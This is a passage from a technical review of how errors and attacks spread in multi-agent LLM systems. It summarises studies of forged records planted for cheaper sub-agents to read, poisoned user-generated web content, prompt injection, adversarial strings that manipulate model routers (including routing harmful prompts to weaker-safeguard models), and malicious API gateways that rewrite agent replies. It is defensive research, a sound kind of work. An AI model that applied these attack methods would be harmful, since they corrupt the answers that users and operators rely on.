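The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the run records, of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean they gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The last column, calculated here from the average completion rates, shows how little the extra work affected the outcome. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Amplification also didn't predict success in their statistical model once they controlled for other features of the designs. That test was weak because each design had a single amplification value for all tasks and models,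 so its effect was hard to separate from the designs' other differences.

Their count of factual errors is more informative. Designs in which agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while the independent design made 4.6% more. The lead agent was especially good at catching omissions. Agents lost track of something already established in 8.3% of cases under the centralised design, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. The hybrid design had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the centralised design, so more checking was not always better.

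Fewer factual errors did not always lead to better task performance. The centralised design raised scores by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but lowered them by 50.3% on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before and the agents spent their budget on messages.

### The effect of more links

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied only which other agents' output each agent could read. Six agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered multiple-choice questions. The team took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer and recorded how often the group's answer flipped. They started with every agent linked to every other and removed links until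 only a chain was left. Their measure of error spread was up to 19% lower in the chain. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often answers actually flipped was probably larger.

Shen and colleagues then ran the test in reverse, using 500 questions that the group had got wrong and one agent that now had the right answer. The correct answer spread 10.5% more when every agent was linked to every other than when the agents were linked in a chain. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires a way to tell them apart.

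An older experiment seems to contradict the result for chains. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems and tested them on code, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance dropped by 23.7% in one-way chains, 10.5% in flat groups and 5.5% in hierarchies.

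The two studies use "chain" differently. All six of Shen's agents saw the question and could answer it themselves, so a chain only limited how many of them heard the wrong answer. Huang's chains divided the work, with one agent writing the code and others planning or testing it, so a fault in the coder affected everything that followed. A spawning tree usually divides the work too, so Huang's chains are the closer comparison for any single path from a sub-agent to the root.

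For the same reason, the good result for hierarchies may not carry over to a parent whose sub-agents do different jobs. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent seeing several versions of the same answer, as when a judge hears two debaters. Von Neumann relied on this kind of redundancy, which is missing when each sub-agent does a different job.

Faults in agents near the top of the hierarchy did more damage. In one system, the coding score was 22.0 when the fault was in the agent that set the tasks and 26.8 when it was in the agent that wrote the code. In another, the scores were 25.3 and 29.3. Bad instructions may therefore do more harm than a bad report, because the agent that receives instructions usually treats them as the definition of its job.

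Huang and colleagues reversed most of the damage by telling agents to challenge what they received and adding an inspector that read and corrected every message. In one of the coding chains, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0.

### What makes errors shrink or grow

Access to the source matters most when agents can't know the answer from training. Yu and colleagues used their error model to find the weakest agent in a workflow and gave that agent retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over the same workflow without retrieval, and the workflow used 16% more tokens. In the chain study, a single agent with retrieved documents was more accurate than three agents without them, although its hallucination score was higher.

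But agents don't always use the evidence they have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 90% of the failed runs from the Magentic-One framework contained evidence that contradicted the mistake, but no agent acted on it. Across all the failures in the study, the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error, so there was usually time to catch it.

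A check has to be independent of the text it tests. Asking a sub-agent whether it is sure can help, as self-revision did in the chain study, but it can't reveal that a figure was already wrong when the sub-agent received it. Another sub-agent can catch that error by going back to the release notes. Earlier checks are better because a raw figure is easier to compare with its source than a conclusion drawn from that figure.

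The number of links between agents matters less than what agents do with the messages, because links carry corrections as well as mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, errors spread fastest where agents were densely connected or where one hub relayed everything. The lead agent in the experiments of Kim and colleagues was also a hub, but it reduced factual errors because it compared results before passing them on. Every parent in a spawning tree is a hub for its own branch. If the sub-agent at depth 1 in the shop example combines its two reports without checking them, the root agent can find a mistake only by checking the sources itself.

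## Experiments with false records read by cheaper sub-agents

Attackers can rarely edit the reports that agents send each other, but they can often add a file or comment that an agent will later read. In a spawning tree, that agent may be a sub-agent running on a cheaper model than the root agent. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested whether a strong root agent still protects the final answer in that case.

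### A forged record among genuine ones

Wang and Mannby wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed the Velra compact, and paired each with a question that had two possible answers. Because the facts were fictional, no model could know the answers from training. A folder held a genuine record with the right answer among other files. The attack added one or more forged documents that supported the wrong answer but left the genuine record in place, so a careful reader could still find the right one.

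Most of the forgeries contained the same two clues. They predated the record that they claimed to correct, and they lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry that every genuine record had. They came in four forms:

- a correction notice, which announced an amendment to the earlier record
- an archivist's note, signed with a senior title, which claimed that others had misread the record
- repetition, in which several sources gave the false version
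- a combined set, with all three of these as five documents in a folder of 35 files

Wang and Mannby also tried a correction notice without the two clues, and an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers. The agents resisted this instruction, which is a prompt injection, wherever it appeared.

The study counts *harmful revisions*, cases where an agent answers a question correctly without interference but gives the attacker's answer once it receives the forged record. This excludes questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

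The agents ran in three harnesses. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and runs its sub-agents. In Claude Code, the root agent ran on Opus 5 and its sub-agents on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the models were GPT-5.6-sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby wrote the third, a reference harness of about 200 lines, so that they could control every prompt.

### Who reads the record

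In one condition the root agent searched the folder itself, and in another it had to delegate the search to a sub-agent. The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180. A dash marks a combination that Wang and Mannby did not run.

| Harness and forgery | Root agent reads | Cheaper model works alone | Cheaper sub-agent reads | Equal sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
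| Claude Code, combined set | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, notice without clues | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined set | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, notice without clues | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Reference harness, combined set | 27 | – | 149 | – |

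With the combined set, Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer once in 180 runs when it read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku 4.5 read them for it. Repetition had no effect in Codex but was very effective in the reference harness, where cheaper sub-agents led to 553 harmful revisions in 900 runs. When the root agents there read the files themselves, they made no harmful revisions in 540 runs.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety is close to that of its weakest reader. The results for the archivist's note fit this well. The delegating system made 20 errors in Claude Code, compared with 22 for Haiku alone, and 44 in Codex, compared with 58 for the cheaper model alone. The combined set fits less well, because Haiku alone gave the wrong answer in 76% of runs and the delegating system in 42%. Something between Haiku's reading and the final answer therefore removed nearly half of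 the errors.

The errors also fell on different facts from run to run. Working alone, Haiku got 22 facts wrong with the archivist's note, but the delegating system got only five of those wrong, along with 15 that Haiku had answered correctly. Across all the experiments, two runs on the same fact differed 13% of the time.

Given variation of this kind, a majority vote among several cheap sub-agents could reduce errors, but only where each sub-agent is usually right. If three Haiku readers voted and their errors were independent, the majority rule from von Neumann's circuits would cut the error rate for the archivist's note from 12% to about 4%, but raise the rate for the combined set from 76% to 85%.

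### What the controls rule out

To test whether a handoff garbles answers even without an attacker, Wang and Mannby repeated the delegation with no forged files in the folder. Neither product made an error in 180 runs, so the earlier errors depended on the forgery.

In the second control, a sub-agent on the same model as the root agent read the records. Harmful revisions almost disappeared, with none in Claude Code, one in Codex and 11 in 540 runs of the reference harness. Delegating the reading was therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the sub-agent also had to be worse than the root agent at spotting the forgery.

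The brief also differed between the conditions. A root agent that read the files itself had to choose between two names, whereas a sub-agent typically had to summarise what the files said about the matter. The third control, the matched brief, gave the sub-agent the root agent's question word for word, but it was possible only in the reference harness, and the paper gives no result for it. Sub-agents on the stronger model also had improvised briefs and did well, so the brief can't be the whole explanation, though a weaker model may depend more on a precise question.

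How a false report is delivered affects whether the root agent adopts its claim. The root agent adopted a sub-agent's false claim in 102 of 120 runs when the report arrived as a tool result, and in 18 of 39 when the same words arrived in a message from a fellow agent.

### What the sub-agent's report leaves out

Claude Code records what sub-agents send back, so Wang and Mannby could read the reports on the combined set. Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it opened the forged files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

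Without that warning, the root agent gave the wrong answer in 54 of 84 runs (64%). With the warning, it did so in 21 of 96 (22%), compared with one in 180 when it read the files itself. Part of the failure therefore lies with the root agent, which accepted the claim despite having the warning in its context.

These figures show an association, since nobody controlled which reports included the warning. Haiku may have left it out in runs where it had already treated the forgery as genuine. The archivist's note gives weaker support. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing provenance in only 55 of 180 runs. The error rate was 13% without the warning and 7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

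In a deeper tree, such details can be lost at more points. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the search results of gpt-researcher, an open-source program that splits a question into subtasks and writes a report on each. At greater depths, each report starts another round of questions and searches. They measured the share of claims in the final report that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims that explain or frame the topic than to plain facts.

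With three planted documents, this share stayed between 13% and 16% at all four depths tested, but the form of the claims changed. In the shallowest runs, the planted story appeared openly as a way of framing the topic. From the second level on, more of it appeared as plain factual statements, which give a reader less reason to ask who is making the argument.

Some of that shift may come from the measure, because each planted document began with an uncontroversial premise, so a true statement in the final report could count as a match. But the share stayed constant, so there is no sign that extra rounds of summary filtered out the planted material.

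Planted documents can also change the briefs. gpt-researcher reads initial search results before it plans its subtasks, so a false story in those results can become its own subtask. The search for that subtask then tends to find more of the planted documents. When Pan and colleagues repeated the user's original question at each round of planning, the weighted share fell from 38.5% to 18.3% in a ten-question test.

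### Less checking after delegation

In Claude Code, the root agent averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it read the combined set itself and 3.2 when it delegated the reading. For the archivist's note, the averages were 4.7 and 2.5. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation gives the root agent no occasion to check a record, although it could spot the problem if it looked.

They present this as a hypothesis. Delegation also changes the root agent's context, and their design can't separate the two effects. A proper test, which they haven't run, would keep delegation in place, force or forbid one look at the original record, and compare the error rates. In the Claude Code runs, the root agent also had no tools for opening files, so it could only follow up on a suspicious report by spawning another sub-agent.

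Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, also found that models can miss misleading content during a long task even when they are able to detect it. They generated documents that each supported a false conclusion and kept 5,933 that five models with web search had classified as misleading. Three of those models then ran research agents on 100 tasks. Across these agents and Google's Gemini Deep Research, a single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%.

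The timing of the document also mattered. In the open-source systems, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was there from the start and 44.2% when it arrived during the search for evidence. The rate was much higher when it arrived just before the final write-up, which left little time for checking. Zhu and colleagues did not compare delegated with direct reading, so their results support the idea that agents often fail to check for errors they could detect, but not that delegation makes this worse.

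### An aggregator without the source

Wang and Mannby followed a false claim one step further in a simulation that described the documents in prompts instead of providing a folder to search. An attacking agent first tried to persuade a worker of the wrong answer. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, a third agent that gave the final answer without seeing the attack or the source. They tested five models as the aggregator, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

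The aggregators made no errors in 780 runs when the worker was honest, but they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs when the attack had fooled it. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 runs, although the attack fooled the workers as often as before.

The 751 errors are weak evidence of the aggregators' judgement, because each aggregator had only one report and no access to the source. The facts were fictional, so background knowledge couldn't help either. In a real system, a parent agent can often compare other reports or open the files. But the experiment shows that a strong model at the top of the tree is not a safeguard by itself.

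Wang and Mannby ran a related simulation to test how much a visible source helps. An agent posing as an expert argued for the wrong answer and gave a citation. When the source was visible, 12 of 13 models never accepted the wrong answer. The exception, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted it on half of the 180 questions. When the source was hidden, Haiku 4.5 accepted it 112 times.

Yet Haiku also had access to the genuine record in the folder experiment, where the combined set fooled it in 136 of 180 runs. A short passage shown directly to a model seems to protect it much better than the same information in one of 35 files.

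### How far the weakest-reader claim holds

Wang and Mannby report two harmful revisions in 1,080 runs in which the root agent read the files itself. Those runs cover only four of the study's 11 combinations of harness and forgery. Across all 11, the root agents gave the attacker's answer in 686 of 2,340 runs, or 29%. With the correction notice, Codex was wrong in 172 of 180 runs in which no sub-agent was involved.

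Delegation therefore does the most damage when the root agent would catch a forgery and the sub-agent would miss it. If both would miss it, delegation adds little damage. The correction notice without clues is an extreme case of this, because a reader cannot tell it from a genuine correction, and accepting it is arguably the right response.

A sub-agent's ability to resist a forgery doesn't simply follow its general ability. In the reference harness, Opus 4.6 made 98 harmful revisions with GPT-4o-mini as its reader, 118 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. Wang and Mannby describe the effect as growing steadily with the weakness of the sub-agent, but gpt-oss-20b is newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and generally more capable.

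In another of their simulations, the ranking was almost reversed. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim in a forged document every time, compared with 26% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Llama-3.3-70B. When a fellow agent merely asserted the false answer, the first two models never adopted it, while Haiku did so 28% of the time. The strongest models seem to follow documents and ignore unsupported opinion, which is sensible but becomes a weakness if they treat a sub-agent's report as a document.

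The title's claim about the weakest *agent* is also broader than the evidence. All eight model pairs in the reference harness, and both products, had a strong root agent. Nobody tested a weak root agent with a strong reader, so the results don't show whether the weakest agent sets the limit or only the agent that reads the source does.

The kind of task matters too. In small tests with the combined set in an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, harmful revisions occurred in none of 59 runs when the root agent read the files, and in 32 of 60 when a cheaper sub-agent did. The attack did not work in a code repository, where Claude Code and Codex ordinarily operate and an agent can check a claim with a single search. In the shop example, the sub-agent that searches the code would probably be safer than the one that reads the release notes.

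Finally, Wang and Mannby forced the root agents to delegate. They removed the file tools in Claude Code and, because Codex has no equivalent setting, instructed the root agent to delegate there. They describe the cheaper reader as each product's default, but according to the current Anthropic and OpenAI manuals, a sub-agent normally inherits its parent's model. OpenAI does recommend GPT-5.6-terra for scans that mostly involve reading, so the tested arrangement is realistic even where it isn't the default.

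### Planted text on public pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied attacks through more public sources, such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. Research agents run many searches for each question, and an attacker can't predict their wording, but the searches often lead to the same pages on these sites. One of the systems they tested found the same video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons.

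Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all with GPT-4o-mini. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often. A program intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising a nonexistent product or business to the short extract from that page, so nothing was posted online. In one example, 12 words about an invented Austin restaurant, Sol Azteca, added to the extract from a Reddit page, led Co-STORM to call the restaurant "highly recommended" and cite that page.

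| System | Searches returned the altered text | Report named the invention | Report named it, when the text was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 38–51%, which corresponds to the last column. Over all runs, the attack succeeded in 22–37% of reports.

The method also worked when the systems read whole discussion threads. Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of threads with a median length of 1,000 words, this time on up to three pages per topic. When a search returned one of these pages, 30–53% of reports named the invented item. In a separate test of Co-STORM with 460 questions about food supplements, 10% of reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

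Results varied widely by topic. With STORM, every report written with access to the altered text named an invented roadside assistance service, but none named an invented cryptocurrency. Searches about supplements for muscle growth or weight loss almost never returned the altered page, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly on those topics.

Dividing the research among agents probably contributed in two ways. More searches gave the altered page more chances to appear. STORM, which found an average of 28 different pages per question, was exposed to it most often, and OmniThink, with about six, least often. Co-STORM's agents also share a knowledge base, which they fill as they talk to one another. Once one agent cited the altered text, it remained available to the others, and an agent cited it every time a search returned it.

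The study can't show how much of the success rate comes from delegation because it has no single agent for comparison. Every agent also ran on the same model, so the study didn't test a strong parent with a weaker reader. The systems also select text differently. OmniThink keeps only the passages most relevant to each section of its report, which may explain why it was the hardest to fool.

Because separate searches so often returned the same page, agreement among several sub-agents could still rest on a single source.

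### Quoting the source, or plain suspicion

Wang and Mannby tested two simple defences in a real harness. Without either defence, a cheaper sub-agent led to 15 harmful revisions in 40 runs. The number fell to three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and to one when a checking step received only a warning that the files might be unreliable.

Both improvements are too large to be due to chance, but 40 runs of each defence are too few to show which is better. The 95% interval for the true error rate is about 3% to 20% for quotation and about 0.4% to 13% for suspicion. When the root agent was told to read the record itself, there were no errors in 40 runs, but this gives up part of the saving intended from delegation.

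In the simulations, quoting the source worked slightly better than only asserting the right answer. A verifier that quoted the source eliminated the errors of all three models tested. One that only asserted the right answer eliminated the errors of two models, but not all of GPT-4o-mini's.

Suspicion may also do harm that these tests could not detect. Every correction in the folder was false, so an agent that rejected all corrections would have had a perfect score. Real archives and release notes contain true corrections, and an agent that distrusts them will keep outdated information. A fair test would mix true and false corrections and count both the false ones accepted and the true ones rejected.

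Quotation has a different limit, because an agent fooled by a forged file may quote the forgery. A program can confirm only that the quoted words appear in the file. The exact wording may show the parent signs of forgery, such as a suspicious date or a missing accession line, but the parent still has to decide whether the file is genuine. Cryptographic provenance is meant to solve that problem.

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the planted comments by measuring how predictable their wording was to a language model, a method that catches the garbled text of some older attacks. The planted comments were slightly more fluent than ordinary ones, so the filter would have removed the wrong comments. Comparing the finished reports did not help either, because a report with an invented product differed little from the clean report on the same question.

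Blocking sites with user-written content stopped the attack. In Co-STORM, the block reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2, while an automatic quality score barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still consider the drop in pages a loss, because the score is not very sensitive to the variety of sources and the block removes first-hand experience that official pages lack.

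## Experiments on attacks against model routers

In the experiments with forged records, the researchers chose in advance which model would read the files. In many systems a router makes that choice during the task, so anyone who can influence the router can influence which model reads the files.

### How a learned router chooses

A learned router gives each request *x* a score S(x), which estimates how much the request needs the better model, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

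strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, weak model if S(x) < τ.

Developers set the threshold τ by scoring sample requests and picking the value that sends, say, half of them to the strong model. The sample has to resemble the real traffic. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold based on chat questions to exam and mathematics questions, and about 98% went to the strong model.

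Other ways of choosing a model have different weak points. A fixed rule, such as one that runs every search sub-agent on a small model, doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so an attacker can't change the choice by rewording it. Fallback starts only after an error or outage, so an attacker would have to make the first model unavailable. When a parent agent picks the model for a sub-agent, a language model makes the choice after reading its whole context, so any text planted there could affect the choice. A cascade, which Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish from routing in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, sends the request to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one only if the answer looks inadequate.

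### Pushing requests up to the strong model

Shafran and colleagues introduced router manipulation as a security problem distinct from attacks on the models themselves. They tested four open-source routers, all trained on human comparisons of model answers. One scores a request by its similarity to past questions, another uses matrix factorisation to predict how well a model suits the request, a third uses a small text classifier, and the fourth uses a fine-tuned language model.

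The attack puts a short string of text in front of the request. An automated search finds a string that raises the router's score, and the same string works on almost any request. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack sent the strong model 73–100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. Strings made for one router worked less reliably on others, with success rates of 16–82% on multiple-choice questions. Plainly telling the router to treat a request as complex did not work well, probably because these routers score text and don't follow instructions in it. An agent that picks models for its sub-agents does follow instructions, so this result may not apply to it.

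The added text did little harm to the answers, and switching models often improved them. On school mathematics problems, scores rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Scores barely changed on the other two sets of questions, because the two models were about equally good at them. The "strong" model in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model even at the time. With GPT-4 as the strong model, mathematics scores rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

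Shafran and colleagues then tried the strings on three commercial routers without knowing how the routers worked. On Unify, the strings moved 79–91% of the weak model's requests to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of requests to the strong model, and the attack moved only 15–21% of the rest. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings moved every request from Llama to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the others had no effect.

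An attack that sends requests to a stronger model mainly harms whoever pays for the model calls. If the stronger model reads a forged record, its answer may even be more reliable than a weaker model's. The opposite attack, which sends requests to a weaker model, helps corrupted information spread.

### Pushing requests down to the weak model

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. They distinguish attacks meant to raise the victim's costs, lower the quality of the answers, or get a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Without an attack, each router sent about half of the requests to each model. The table shows the results when the attacker could see the router's scores. The first three columns of results come from school mathematics problems and the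 last two from 250 harmful prompts.

| Router | Moved up to strong model | Moved down to weak model | Mathematics score after downward attack | Harmful prompts moved down | Harmful answers after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 34.0 → 18.1 | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 38.0 → 15.1 | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 71.4% | 38.0 → 21.5 | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
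| Language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 33.0 → 33.8 | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

Downward attacks were less successful against every router and mostly failed against the language-model router. The search tends to produce gibberish, and its rare words make a request look more complex, which raises its score. Attack text in ordinary language, written by a language model without access to the router, worked better on this router, moving 29.8% of the mathematics problems and 35.8% of the harmful prompts.

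The change of model explains the lower mathematics scores almost exactly. By itself, GPT-4o scored 58 on these problems and Mixtral scored 14. The attack on the matrix factorisation router sent 97.4% of all requests to Mixtral, so the expected score is

0.974 × 14 + 0.026 × 58 = 15.1,

which is what Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured. The added text did no visible damage of its own, so a user who looked only at the answer would see an ordinary mistake by an ordinary model.

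In the tests of cost and quality, the attacker intercepts a user's request and adds text to it. Someone with that much access could usually change the question itself. In an agent system, the attacker's text would more realistically come from a web page or file that becomes part of the input the router scores. Neither study tested this, so the success rates above may not apply to a long context in which the attacker controls only a few sentences.

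### Filters, votes and trusted labels

The first attack strings were gibberish, so a simple filter could find them by measuring how unpredictable the text was. For one router, Shafran and colleagues caught 97% of the altered requests this way while wrongly flagging 3% of normal ones. They then changed the search for attack strings to favour more natural text, and the same filter caught none of the resulting requests.

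The defence in *RerouteGuard* is a small classifier that compares each new request with four known normal ones. It blocks the request if it classifies more than two of the four pairs as different in kind. It takes about 0.009 seconds and detected nearly all the attacks in tests. Attackers who adapted to the classifier but could see only scores never succeeded, while those with full access to the router and the classifier succeeded 26–32% of the time.

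Those tests used equal numbers of normal and altered requests, but attacks are probably rare in real traffic. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average false alarm rate below 2.5%. At a rate of 2.5%, with one attack in every 1,000 requests, the filter would block about 25 normal requests for each attack. The tests also used attacks that push simple requests up to the strong model, so the filter's value against attacks that push requests down to a weaker model is less certain.

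Even when the four routers decided by majority vote, 99–100% of the attacks still succeeded. All four were trained on the same kind of data, and strings that worked against one tended to work against the others. This is another case of shared errors, here among the components that choose the models.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends keeping untrusted text out of the routing decision and relying instead on facts that the calling program supplies, such as the type of task. In the shop example, the program could label the release-notes task "reads outside web pages", and every task with that label would go to the strong model. Nothing written on a page could then change the choice of model, but the shop would pay for the strong model even when the page was harmless. The paper also warns about routers that learn from their own past decisions, because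 an attacker who submits many requests could gradually bias the next version.

### Gateways between the agent and the model

An attacker who controls an agent's connection to its model can attack the agent without fooling a router. Many agents reach models through a gateway (often called an API router in the literature), a service that offers several providers' models at one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. This lets it read and change everything that passes, and the agent can't tell whether a reply is the one the model produced.

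Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for gateways that abuse this position. They bought access to 28 and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into replies, and two waited for particular conditions before attacking, which makes them harder to catch in a test. Another 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The 2% rate of malicious code comes from cheap resellers and free services, and large established gateways may be much safer. But established software can also be a route for attack. In March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source gateway, with malicious code that collected passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

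In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through a malicious gateway that altered replies in four ways, from replacing the whole reply to rewriting the explanation so that it matched a harmful action. None of the agents stopped any of the attacks without extra defences. Lists of permitted commands and a review by another language model helped only partly.

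Even if the model behaved correctly, the agent would still carry out an action that the model never chose, which distinguishes these attacks from the usual form of prompt injection. If every agent in a tree uses the same gateway, one sub-agent can't independently check another's report, since the gateway can alter the model's replies to both.

Fu and colleagues argue that providers should guarantee the integrity of their output, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. Either measure could show that nobody changed a reply in transit, which is a form of provenance, but neither would show that the reply is true.

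### When another model answers

A reseller can also leave the text alone but use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formalised the problem of detecting this from the answers alone. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in depth.

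To identify a model, they mainly asked it a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model they tested, the answers matched a different model from the one being sold. Accuracy could also be far lower than through the official service. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

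The fingerprint identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three resellers, so something other than a different model may have caused its drop in medical accuracy, the largest found. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to cheat customers would be unlikely to make that swap. The fingerprint was right 96% of the time in a controlled test, so error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match to a different model as support for substitution, but not as proof of it or of an intent to deceive.

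A substituted model can pass an ordinary quality check. The model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, but on competition mathematics they score 14.4% and 3.3%.

Occasional substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test for detecting when a service replaces only some answers. In one case, 10% of a Qwen model's answers came from the previous release through an outside provider. The test had a 33–69% chance of detecting this with 200 requests, depending on the prompts, and a 62–93% chance with 400. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the chance of detection never exceeded 7%. An agent tree that makes a few dozen calls per task could not detect such a change from one task's answers.

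### Why routing weakens testing

If a tree has five agents and each can run on any of three models, there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and a safety test covers only the ones it was run on. Running a 180-question test on every configuration would take 43,740 runs. Testers could instead use 11 well-chosen configurations, which are enough to include every combination of models at every pair of positions. These would catch a failure that needs a strong parent and a weak reader, but could miss one that depends on three agents. A router that chooses a new model at every step creates many more than 243 configurations.

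Recorded runs are a poor substitute for new ones when the model changes partway through a task. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents mid-task and let either the same model or another one continue. After an early switch from a larger to a smaller model, the later actions differed from the original ones by 0.90 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, compared with 0.23 when the same model continued. Only 8% of the recorded steps after that switch matched a situation the new run reached, and only 3% did after an early switch from the smaller model to the larger.

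Gonuguntla also used separate recorded runs of the larger or smaller model to predict whether a task would succeed after a switch. The predictions missed all three actual successes and forecast two that did not occur. Five cases are very few, and both models were small and rarely solved a task, so the experiment provides better evidence about changed actions than about changed outcomes. Still, a recorded run in which an agent caught a forgery is weak evidence that the agent would catch it after a change of model.

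A test of the strong model alone can also badly understate the risk of a mixed system. Suppose a router sends 30% of reads to a model that fails 42% of the time and the rest to one that fails 0.6% of the time, the rates for Haiku and Opus as readers of the combined forgeries in Claude Code. The mean failure rate is

0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.130,

or about 13%. Over five reads, the chance of at least one failure is

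1 − (1 − 0.130)⁵ ≈ 0.50.

The calculation assumes that every read includes a forgery of this kind, that the router's choice doesn't depend on how hard the forgery is to spot, and that neither its choices nor the failures depend on earlier reads. If only one read in ten included a forgery, the chance of at least one failure would be about 6%. If the router instead chose one model for the whole task, the mean failure rate would stay at 13%, but the chance of at least one failure would fall to 30%, because the failures would be concentrated in the tasks that went to the weak model. That chance would be 93% if an attacker could push all five reads to the weak model, and 3% if the strong model handled all five.

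### The case for routing

Developers use routers mainly to save money. In the attack experiments, OpenRouter normally answered the 72 test questions for $0.03, compared with $0.25 when every question went to GPT-4o. A team with a fixed budget could spend the difference on checking sources or on a second reading of important files.

Routing can also improve answers, because models have different strengths. Moslem and Kelleher conclude from their survey that a well-designed router can outperform the best single model in its pool. For a cascade, the condition is easy to state:

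cascade's error rate − strong model's error rate = *k* × (*w* − *s*).

Here *k* is the share of requests the cheap model keeps, *w* is its error rate on them, and *s* is the error rate the strong model would have had on the same requests. The cascade is more accurate than the strong model alone only if *w* is below *s*. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) argues that cascades are generally less reliable than their strongest model even without an attack. An attacker can widen this accuracy gap by making the cheap model's wrong answers look good enough to keep, which raises both *k* and *w*.

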